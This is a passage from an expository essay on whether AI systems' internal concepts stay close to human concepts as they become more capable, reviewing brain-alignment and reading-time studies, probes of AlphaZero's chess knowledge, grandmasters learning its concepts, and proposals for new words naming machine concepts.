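| Weak network | Low | It lacks room for the concepts it needs and uses confused substitutes |
| Near human level | High | Its concepts are crisp and resemble human ones |
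| Beyond human level | Falling | Its concepts are still crisp but increasingly alien |

A linear regression that predicts house prices might add a fixed sum for every extra square metre, which is easy to follow. A weak image network is harder to understand. It may, for instance, use a single unit for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A larger network has room to represent them separately, which can make it easier to interpret. Olah gives the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier he finds easier to interpret than the older, less accurate AlexNet.

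Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, found this evidence weak when he reviewed the post about a year later. Researchers often study a unit by searching for the image that activates it most, and a wide enough search turns up bizarre, unrecognizable images. Filan took this as a sign that nobody really knows what these units represent. He added that a model could use simple concepts that are hard to find inside it, just as neuroscientists struggle to find people's concepts in the brain.

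Hubinger's post gives no example of the final fall. A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, belonged on the curve. Olah replied that he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could still understand them with effort. He expected concepts on the downward slope to take more and more work to master, but to be extremely useful to anyone who did. Hubinger suspected that the fall reflects the limits of an unaided person, and that someone with help from other AI systems might keep up.

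A model can be interpretable even when some of its concepts differ from people's. The high-low frequency detectors that Olah's team found in vision networks make sense once someone explains them, but hardly anyone had the concept before. Such concepts lower a model's agreement with people without making the model impossible to understand. If Olah is right, agreement should begin to fall sooner than interpretability.

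To confirm the conjecture, researchers would need to find a measure of agreement that rises until models reach about human level in some domain and then falls, in more than one family of models. Agreement that kept rising, or stayed high, far beyond human level would count against the conjecture. A fall that began long before human level would also be evidence against premise 4, but would need a different explanation from Olah's. Levelling off is harder to interpret, because a score can stop rising when it reaches the limit of what it can measure.

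### Vision models past the peak

Some image classifiers already recognise objects as accurately as people do, so they are a natural place to look for a decline. In the early years of deep learning, researchers found that the better a network recognised objects, the better its units predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a primate brain area involved in object recognition. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this relationship has reversed, and they found a turning point on each of three tests.

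| Test | What it compares with the model | Model at the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score | Responses of monkeys' neurons to images | A recurrent network |
| Image-mapped recordings | Responses of monkeys' neurons to different parts of an image | TResNet, a faster version of a standard network |
| ClickMe | The parts of an image that people find useful for recognising the object | A network trained to resist adversarial images |

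On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models, agreement rose with accuracy until models classified about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Models at that level explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate models explained less.

For the image-mapped recordings, Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of models from a public library that covers a decade of computer vision. Compared with five people who had labelled most of the same test photographs, 111 models were about as accurate and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019.

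In ClickMe, people highlight the parts of a picture that would help a virtual student recognise the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these highlights with the pixels that most influenced each model's decision. The model that best matched people captured about half of the variation in their highlights, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate models. Some models relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

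This is the clearest evidence of a decline, but it only partly fits Olah's explanation. The 70% mark is probably well below human level, since most modern classifiers exceed it and fewer than a third of the models in the second test were as accurate as people. Models that start to diverge there do so before they have mastered human concepts, perhaps because they have learned peculiarities of the training photographs that raise their accuracy.

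Two of the three peaks also belong to unusual models. Recurrence, in which a network processes its own earlier results again, is a known feature of primate vision, and training against adversarial images discourages a network from using details that people can't see. This may partly explain the drop after these models. It doesn't explain the second test, because TResNet is a more ordinary network.

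Doing "better than people" on ImageNet means matching its labels more often than people do. People chose the categories and supplied the labels, so a more accurate model agrees more with human categories, at least on these photographs. It diverges from people in the evidence it uses. For example, a classifier might recognise boats by the water around them and label nearly every boat correctly. Its mistake would show only in photographs of boats on land.

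Nor does a lower agreement score always mean that a model has lost human concepts. Suppose a model's similarity table consists of the human table plus *w* times another table, which varies as much as the human one but is unrelated to it. The correlation between the model and people is then

1 / √(1 + *w*²),

which falls from 1 to 0.71 as *w* rises from 0 to 1, and to 0.45 when *w* is 2. The human distinctions are all still there, but the model has added others.

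The two tests on monkeys are less open to this explanation. They predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the model's units, which can give irrelevant units no weight. However, the procedure first compresses each model's vectors into fewer dimensions, which could discard human-like distinctions that have come to account for little of the variation in those vectors. The decline on these tests is therefore fairly good evidence that models' features have changed, but it doesn't prove that the old ones are gone.

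The decline also isn't inevitable. Linsley and colleagues trained classifiers to use the parts of images that people had highlighted, a method they call harmonization. These models made more human-like decisions and predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better. As with Muttenthaler and colleagues' odd-one-out judgments, using human data brought models closer to people when higher accuracy alone did not.

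### Reading times

Knowing more than people do can make a model less like them, as an older result about language shows. Readers slow down at words they don't expect. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the word's probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10. Language models estimate these probabilities, so researchers can test how well a model's surprisal predicts people's reading times.

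At first, models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted reading times better. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found the opposite among 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used data from 181 people who read stories at their own pace, and eye movements from ten people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted reading times from simple factors such as word length, then measured how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction. In every family, the improvement shrank with each increase in model size.

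The larger models' errors were concentrated on nouns and adjectives, and names were a clear example. Suppose an editorial mentions a little-known senator. A small model might give the surname a probability of 1/1,024, while a large one trained on many articles about the senator gives it 1/8. The large model's surprisal therefore predicts a much shorter reading delay, but most readers know little about the senator and still slow down.

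Agreement with people depends on the amount of training as well as the size of the model. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) reports that most models of contemporary size fit reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), and diverge from people with further training. Newly trained smaller models also reached a point after which they predicted reading times less well as they got better at predicting text.

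Later work has added evidence of the decline. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes studies in which researchers combined a model's surprisal with simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Adding these statistics improved predictions of reading time more when the language model was more powerful. The large models had apparently moved away from the simple expectations that guide people's eyes as they read.

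This fits the general worry behind premise 4, because the difference comes from a memory far larger than any person's. But it is a difference in expectations rather than concepts. A political journalist is less surprised by the senator's name than other readers are, but they all mean the same thing by "senator". If journalists read such articles faster, that would not show that their concepts differ from other readers'.

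### Brain activity during training

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, looked for a similar turning point in data from the human language network, a set of brain areas specialised for understanding and producing language. They tested language models of eight sizes, using copies saved at 34 points in training, up to about 300 billion tokens. The tests used five sets of brain recordings and one set of behavioural data.

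*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises results in which models' agreement with the brain's language network peaked between 2 and 8 billion training tokens, then levelled off or declined. Agreement followed the models' formal competence (their command of the rules and patterns of language) more closely than their functional competence (their ability to use language for things like reasoning and applying world knowledge).

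The peak came within the first 3% of training, before the models had acquired most of their useful abilities. By most standards they were then far below human level, but a model may surpass people at predicting the next word long before it reasons as well as they do. Where the peak lies relative to human level therefore depends on which ability one measures. AlKhamissi and colleagues asked whether the divergence begins when models surpass people at next-word prediction.

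The result doesn't suggest that the models lost human concepts as they learned more about the world. The language network handles only some of the brain's functions, so we shouldn't expect a model that has mastered grammar to resemble it more after learning arithmetic or history. The levelling off could also come from the measure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* notes that the strongest language models already explain close to 100% of the explainable variation in some brain recordings, which leaves little room for improvement.

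There is some evidence that models need the features they share with the brain. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers altered language models to remove their agreement with brain recordings while trying to preserve their ability to model text. The altered models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that had kept the agreement. If this holds for stronger models, they are unlikely to lose these features as long as they have to handle language well. But the tasks tested knowledge of language, so the finding provides little evidence about concepts such as "harmful".

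### Evidence that agreement keeps rising

The largest comparison suggests that agreement rises with capability. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The 594 vision models received the photographs, and the 36 language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, received human-written captions of them. The researchers used CKA to compare the models' similarity tables with those from many brain regions.

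Better models agreed more with the brain. Agreement had a correlation of 0.89 with a combined score on several tests of ability among language models, and 0.53 with ImageNet accuracy among vision models. Shen and colleagues saw diminishing returns, but found that agreement kept increasing even as models approached the top of the benchmarks. The evidence for diminishing returns is slight, since for the language models a flattening curve explained 80% of the variation and a straight line 78%.

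They also followed one family of language models and one of vision models through training, and found that agreement with the brain rose before performance did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability. This order can't establish that, because early training could produce brain-like features that later abilities don't depend on. But an early rise is compatible with the early peak that AlKhamissi and colleagues found.

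A correlation across the whole range of models can hide a decline at the top. Suppose ten models have ability scores from 1 to 10, and their agreement scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 7 and 6. Agreement falls for the two strongest models, but the correlation between ability and agreement is still about 0.91. Linsley and colleagues looked for a turning point, which a single correlation cannot detect.

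Raw CKA can also be high by chance, because it rises with the effective dimension of a model's vectors even when two systems have nothing in common. Shen and colleagues report that the models' scores against one person's brain correlated with their scores against another's at 0.970 to 1.000. They take this as a sign of universal principles, but the same result would be expected if the scores depended mostly on the models, since a model with a high chance level would score well against anyone's brain. Only a comparison with a suitable chance level can distinguish these explanations.

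### The control for vector size

The size of a model's vectors affects other measures of agreement too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies, most of which fit a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's vectors to the brain recordings. A longer vector gives the fit more numbers to combine, so it can predict the recordings better even if the model has learned nothing.

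In one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues measured this effect by comparing each trained model with an untrained one of the same design and vector size. This comparison can change the conclusion, as some invented figures show.

| Model | Variation explained, untrained | Variation explained, trained | Added by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 22% | 12 points |
| Large | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

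The large trained model has the higher score, but training added more to the small one. When Lin and colleagues corrected for this, the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed. Larger models did not agree better with the brain, and training may have contributed less to them.

The correction could remove some real agreement, because part of what an untrained network explains isn't due to vector size. The network still gives different words different vectors, and the brain distinguishes those words too. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Antonello and colleagues in which longer vectors without better performance could make the brain predictions worse. That is hard to explain if length alone produces the benefit of scale.

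López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that agreement with the brain tends to increase with scale and performance, though neither fully accounts for it. That seems a reasonable summary of the uncorrected results, and four of the studies they cite support it fairly directly. But they also review work by Hosseini and colleagues, who found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, already came close to the maximum agreement. This finding and Lin's control make it doubtful that the gains among very large models come from a growing resemblance to people.

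### Convergence on some dimensions only

A single score for all of language could hide opposite trends in different kinds of meaning. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) therefore examined ten dimensions separately in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*. The dimensions included space, time, emotion, causality and animacy (roughly, how strongly a word relates to living things). Twenty Mandarin speakers and five language models rated 766 nouns and verbs on each dimension. The researchers ranked the models by estimated size in the order GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

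Hong and colleagues found that larger models' ratings were closer to people's on eight of the ten dimensions, with no significant trend for emotion or animacy. They also compared how the dimensions relate to one another, and found that space was most clearly separate from the others in people's ratings, while animacy was in the models'.

The researchers then tested the ratings on recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from one person telling eight stories and 22 people listening to them. For each dimension, they estimated how the speaker's brain activity changed with the ratings of the words, and used this to predict the listeners' brain activity. Every model's ratings predicted the listeners' activity about as well as human ratings did.

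But the predictions came from different patterns. Hong and colleagues measured the share of a model's contribution that human ratings already covered. This share grew with model size for every dimension except emotion and causality, and it was lowest for emotion. It grew for animacy, but in a separate comparison of brain patterns, models still differed most from people on that dimension.

Emotion is therefore the only dimension that improved on neither the ratings nor the overlap. The ratings could be flat because even the weakest model was already close to people, but the low overlap in the brain data makes that less likely to be the full explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that bodily states and personal relationships shape what emotional words mean to people, and that text only partly conveys this. Their study doesn't test this directly, since all the models learned mainly from text.

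The upward trend rests on only five models, and much of it could come from the gap between GPT-3.5 and the other four. DeepSeek-V3, which Hong and colleagues rank as the second smallest, overlapped with people about as much as GPT-4.1 did, so agreement doesn't rise smoothly with size. They treat their ranking as a rough stand-in for capability because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models.

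Agreement with people did not fall on any of the ten dimensions in the way Olah predicted. If stronger models converge with people on space and time but make no progress on emotion, future models are more likely to match human concepts on some dimensions and still differ on others than to move away from human concepts in general.

### Whether the results conflict

The studies differ in the models they tested, in the human or animal data they used, and in what they counted as capability.

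| Study | Models | Compared with | Agreement as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | Hundreds of image classifiers, up to EVA-02 | Monkeys' neurons and the image parts people highlight | Rises, then falls |
| Oh and Schuler | 17 language models, up to 66 billion parameters | Reading times | Falls |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Language models of eight sizes, at 34 points in training | The human language network | Rises, then levels off or falls |
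| Shen and colleagues | 594 vision models and 36 language models | Scans of people viewing photographs | Rises |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek-V3 | Word ratings and brain activity during stories | Rises on most dimensions |

Some of these results are easy to reconcile. The studies of reading times and highlighted image parts concern how a system arrives at an answer, such as how much it remembers or which pixels it uses, while Hong and colleagues' ratings concern what words mean. A model could become less like people in how it arrives at answers and more like them in how it rates word meanings.

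The studies by Linsley and by Shen are harder to reconcile, because both relate ImageNet accuracy to brain activity. Part of the difference may come from how finely each study measured that activity. A brain scan combines the activity of many neurons at each point, so it can miss changes that appear in recordings from individual neurons. Linsley and colleagues also followed the best-matching models at each level of accuracy, while Shen's correlation includes both good and bad matches. Even so, Shen and colleagues found that agreement was still rising among the strongest models. Applying both measures to the same models, with a correction for vector size, would show whether the disagreement is real.

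The two sets of results on language models and the brain may conflict less than they seem to. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked at areas specialised for language, whereas the language models in Shen's study agreed most with areas involved in emotion, memory and combining information. Agreement might have stopped growing in the language areas but kept growing in the others. Vector size could also explain the difference between the results, since Shen's largest language model had 144 times as many parameters as the smallest.

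Tests that ask a model for its judgments don't necessarily show which concepts it uses, because a model can predict how people use a word without relying on the concept in its own planning. More capable models should be better at such predictions. If Hong's ratings kept rising, that would show that models still *know* human concepts, but it couldn't refute Olah's conjecture, which is about the concepts inside them. The brain comparisons by Shen and AlKhamissi use internal vectors, but so far they don't show which concepts those vectors contain.

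There is also the least data on the most capable models. EVA-02 dates from 2023, and it outperforms people only slightly, and only at labelling photographs. GPT-4.1, from 2025, is the newest language model in these five studies. The 77-model comparison of object similarity did add the stronger GPT-5.4, which matched people less well than several weaker models, but one model can't establish a trend.

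For most everyday concepts, it isn't clear what better-than-human performance would be, because people's usage sets the standard for what counts as a chair or an insult. The fall in agreement that Olah describes is easier to test in fields where success doesn't depend on human opinion, such as chess, where the strongest programs have been far better than any person for many years.

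## What concepts a system has once it surpasses people

Chess can be used to test whether a system that surpasses people still has human concepts, because over centuries players have named the ideas they use, such as king safety or a pinned piece. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a superhuman program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search plays out promising moves, using the network to judge where they lead. The network learns to predict the results of the search, so each part improves the other.

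### Reading human concepts from the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They treated a concept as a rule that assigns a number to a chess position. The rule for "bishop pair", for instance, gives 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. They took many rules from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers had written human chess knowledge into formulas, and added 116 of their own.

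McGrath and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple formulas used to predict a concept from a network's internal numbers. Each layer of AlphaZero's main network has 16,384 such numbers, and the probe multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. They pushed most of the weights to zero so that a probe couldn't compute a complicated concept by itself. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on new ones, repeating this for every layer and for many stages of training.

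For concepts with a range of values, the score is

*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

If three positions have true values of 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the score is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

A high probe score is weak evidence that the network learned a concept if the concept is obvious from the board. A probe can read the number of queens from the network's input, for example. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, and looked for concepts that training made easier to read.

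| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | Above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
| Whether a player can capture the enemy queen, or threatens checkmate | High accuracy |
| Stockfish's score for all threats together | Lower accuracy, with a drop in later layers |
| Some patterns of pawns | Low accuracy, near zero in a few cases |

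Many concepts became readable around training step 32,000 of one million. The network's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly at about the same time.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from the difference between the two players in the number of each kind of piece. The weights show how much each piece is worth to the network. The journal version (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that by about 128,000 training steps these values had come close to the ones beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns.

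This is some of the best evidence that a domain itself can favour human concepts. Human games and human labels can't explain the match, which leaves the rules of chess and the pressure to win. But the rules are also the reason for caution. Checkmate is part of them, so any strong player has to keep track of threats to the king. King safety and the value of a queen are less trivial because they aren't stated in the rules, but they still follow from a small, fixed set of rules, whereas concepts like "promise" and "harm" do not.

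Separate training runs agreed on concepts more than on moves. A second run learned the concepts in much the same way as the first. But four runs split over a well-known opening in which many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the other reply 86% to 89%. Networks with similar concepts can therefore still make different choices, at least when the options are about equally good.

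### Why a readable concept may go unused

A probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. Suppose a network has no concept of castling, a move that puts the king next to a rook, but does represent whether a rook is next to the king. In most games the two occur together, so a probe for "has castled" would score well. Testing the probe on new games wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same correlation holds there.

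A network can also compute something and then make little use of it. Stockfish's imbalance score adjusts for particular combinations of pieces. McGrath and colleagues could read this score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer of the main network. When they predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts, imbalance had almost no weight, so it apparently plays no direct part in that evaluation.

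The natural way to test whether a network uses a concept is to change the concept and see whether the output changes, but in chess, changing one concept often changes another. For example, if a queen is under attack and also shields its own king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Editing the network's activations instead of the position avoids this problem, but it can produce a combination that never occurs in play, and the later layers may then produce nonsense.

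In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took puzzles that people had grouped by strategic theme, found a direction in AlphaZero's internal space for each theme, and shifted the network's vectors slightly along it. The network then solved more of the puzzles on that theme, and the improvement was largest for the directions that best separated good lines of play from bad ones in a separate test. So at least some directions that correspond to human ideas affect AlphaZero's choice of moves. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's score, though it covers only a limited set of themes.

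### Where the match with human concepts weakens

Some concepts became harder to detect in AlphaZero's network as it improved. The network's match with Stockfish's threat score rose during training and then fell, which on its own fits Olah's curve. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material (the pieces each side has left) also became harder to predict from the later layers.

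But there are less dramatic explanations. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use threats and material in an early layer to calculate something else and then discard them, or may store them in a form that a simple weighted sum can't recover. Stockfish's formulas also include judgments about how much each threat matters, so a network could recognise every threat that a person would and still produce a different total value. The high accuracy for specific threats, such as the capture of a queen, makes this plausible.

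Even the probes' errors can have an ordinary cause. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 cases where it was much too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches further ahead during exchanges, so its formula can ignore a capture that the opponent is about to answer. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The two programs represent such positions differently because they search differently, even though both have the concept of a queen.

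The larger gap is in what the probes were not built to detect. Most of the human concepts were fully readable by about the tenth of the network's 20 main layers, and the later layers did something else. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that finds recurring patterns in the network's activity without starting from human concepts, but they could not explain most of the patterns it found in the later layers. Some may be human concepts that nobody thought to include, some may relate to choosing a move, and others may be concepts that people lack.

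### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, journal version 2025). They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on, and assumed that AlphaZero represents each one as a direction in its internal space.

Their method starts from a choice. In a given position, AlphaZero's search settles on one line of play and rejects others. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line. Writing **v** for the concept's direction, **z**⁺ for the network's vector at a step of the chosen line and **z**⁻ for its vector at the same step of a rejected line, the method requires

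**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, and looks for a direction that satisfies this with as few non-zero entries as possible. Suppose each position had only two numbers, and the chosen line ran through (2, 1) and (3, 1) while the rejected one ran through (1, 2) and (1, 3). The direction (1, 0) gives the chosen line 2 and then 3, against 1 and 1 for the rejected line, so it qualifies. The direction (0, 1) does not. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

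This produces many candidates, which Schut and colleagues filtered in several ways. To favour advanced ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

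The last filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran human and AlphaZero games through the network and tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set of games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty filter measures what people play, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky under time pressure. Schut and colleagues note that people often prefer simple, safe moves, while AlphaZero has no reason to save energy or finish quickly. The two sets of games also differed only modestly. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for the human games.

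### What four grandmasters learned

Four of the world's best players took part in the study: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Gukesh Dommaraju and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players.

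| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a different square, which tempted the opponent to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move slightly weakened the opponent's king. In one continuation, that weakness allows White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position, while without the pawn move the same sacrifice loses. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles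 to solving two.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. The puzzles used before and after the players studied AlphaZero's solutions may have differed in difficulty, although the researchers divided them at random. Studying the solutions may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them the particular concepts. A comparison group that studied solutions to unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would help separate these explanations.

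The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn. A concept reached the grandmasters only if a student had already learned it from a few examples, so the selection favoured learnable concepts. The 97.6% isn't the share that people can't learn either, because many candidates were ideas that players already know or that applied to a single position. The student was also a version of AlphaZero, and what is easy for it may be hard for a person, or the reverse. The search also excluded concepts that don't correspond to a single direction.

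### Adding, refining and replacing

A system could go beyond human concepts in three ways. It could add new concepts and leave the old ones unchanged. It could refine an old concept by dividing or adjusting it, so that the new version agrees with the old one in familiar cases. Or it could replace an old concept altogether.

The move from Newton's physics to Einstein's shows how these differ. In Newton's physics, an object's mass is the same at every speed, and the mass of two objects together is the sum of their masses. Relativity has two quantities that resemble it. Rest mass, *m*, doesn't depend on speed. Relativistic mass does, and equals

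*m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the object's speed and *c* the speed of light. For an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion. For a one-kilogram ball at 60% of the speed of light, the rest mass is still 1 kilogram and the relativistic mass is 1.25.

Relativity split Newton's concept of mass into two, rest mass and relativistic mass, which agree at everyday speeds. Although this looks like refinement, neither new concept keeps both the additivity of Newton's mass and its independence of speed. Rest masses don't add up. If two balls, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram, fly towards each other at 60% of the speed of light, the rest mass of the pair is 2.5 kilograms. Relativistic masses do add up, but they change with speed. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn concluded that Einstein's mass is a different concept from Newton's, even at low speeds where measurements of them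 agree.

Relativity also added concepts, such as curved spacetime, that don't replace any everyday concept. And a physicist could replace mass by working only with energy *E* and momentum *p*. Anyone who needed the rest mass could still calculate it as √(*E*² − *p*²*c*²)/*c*². Similarly, a natural latent guarantees that a translation exists, but not that the system uses the result.

The differences matter to someone who gives instructions in the old terms. If a system has only added concepts, "keep the mass below 1.1 kilograms" means what it always did. If the system has refined the concept of mass, the instruction is clear for an object at rest but ambiguous for one moving close to the speed of light, and the person giving it may not know that it needs clarifying. If the system has replaced the concept, the instruction works only if the system translates it into its new concepts.

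### Which of these happened in chess

The chess evidence best fits the view that a system adds new concepts to the human ones. Many human concepts could still be read from the fully trained network, alongside much activity that nobody has explained. The concepts that Schut and colleagues found are mostly new combinations of known ideas, such as provoking a weakness now to make a sacrifice work later. They can still count as new, just as human players formed the concept of a fork by combining two simpler ideas, a single piece and two simultaneous attacks.

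Some of the difference may come from how a system weighs concepts that people already have. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to material and more to space and the activity of its pieces. It also switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player who knows all the same concepts but weighs them differently will make surprising moves. In one puzzle, a grandmaster understood that AlphaZero's pawn advance gained space but rejected it because the opponent could then hold on to extra material. AlphaZero gave more weight to the space.

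AlphaZero may have refined the concept of material. Its piece values match the textbook on average, but it will give up a queen when the position justifies it. Strong players do this too, so AlphaZero differs from them in degree, and its declining match with Stockfish's formula could reflect a more precise version of the same concept.

I see no clear case of replacement. Probes recover threats and material less well from the later layers, as they might if other concepts were replacing them, but the network still computes both in its earlier layers. The tests are also poorly suited to detecting replacement. A probe can show that a chosen human concept is still present, but when it fails, the concept may be gone or stored in a more complicated form, and the probe can't identify what took its place. All the probes used positions from human games, where human concepts are most likely to fit.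 Running them on positions from AlphaZero's own games would be a stricter test.

So a modest form of premise 4 holds in chess. A system can far surpass people and still contain many of their concepts, though not necessarily at the point where it makes its decisions.

### New words for machine concepts

If a system that surpasses people mainly adds new concepts, people will need a way to talk about them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words, some to name machine concepts for people to learn and others to name human concepts precisely enough for a machine to follow. Physicists did something similar when they began to write "rest mass" where "mass" had become ambiguous.

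A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and "thing" conveys almost nothing. Likewise, a full description of a network's calculations is too specific, and a summary of its test scores is too general. Hewitt and colleagues want words between these extremes that people could also combine with ordinary language, as "house" combines with "boat" in "houseboat".

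A new word can also guard against wishful thinking. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would instead give it a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to remind readers that the unit may differ from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has yet found.

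Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary language may be able to capture any concept, but they think relying on such descriptions is impractical, like having to describe a house each time you want to mention one. They also concede that naming a concept doesn't make it understandable. A word helps only when the concept is just beyond what a person already grasps, which is one reason Schut and colleagues chose world-class players.

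Hewitt and colleagues also reject the view that larger models will automatically close the gap between their concepts and people's. They point to adversarial examples, which fool models in ways that people can't follow. They also argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, because by definition these systems can do things that people don't know how to do. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a system can surpass people by searching through more possibilities with the same concepts, as the early chess programs largely did. Hewitt and colleagues also assume that people and machines conceive of the world differently, so their paper is not independent evidence that they do.

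As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary by learning a vector for each and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They used preference data, which records the better of two responses by some standard, to create one word for a required length and another for variety. They report that putting the first word in a request controlled the length of the answers, and that the second produced more varied answers.

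These two words show that a new word can carry a precise instruction, but people already have the concepts of length and variety. A third word, which stands for what the model itself treats as a good response, comes closer to the harder problem of teaching people a concept they lack. People can learn what it means by using it in requests and studying the answers. The grandmasters also learned from examples without a definition, but they could check their choices against AlphaZero's moves, and winning games showed that those moves were good. There is no such independent test of what the model treats as a good response, so a person who learns the word may learn the model's mistakes along with its insights.

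## What partial agreement means for teaching an AI human values

People usually teach concepts through examples rather than complete definitions. A parent points at a few dogs and says "dog", and a company training a chatbot pays people to mark some of its answers as harmful. The learner has to extend these labels to cases that nobody has labelled. If it groups things differently from the teacher, it can fit every example and still learn a different concept from the one the teacher meant.

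*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a thought experiment by Quine in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", and pointing at more rabbits can't rule these out. Most linguists would guess "rabbit" anyway, because they expect the speaker to divide the scene as they do. That expectation is less safe with a machine. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves.

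The same problem arises when an AI learns human values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a robot whose owner penalizes it for stealing candy. If the robot groups actions as people do, it will avoid other thefts too, but if it groups them by the objects involved, it may avoid candy and still steal a car.

### How much a mismatch costs

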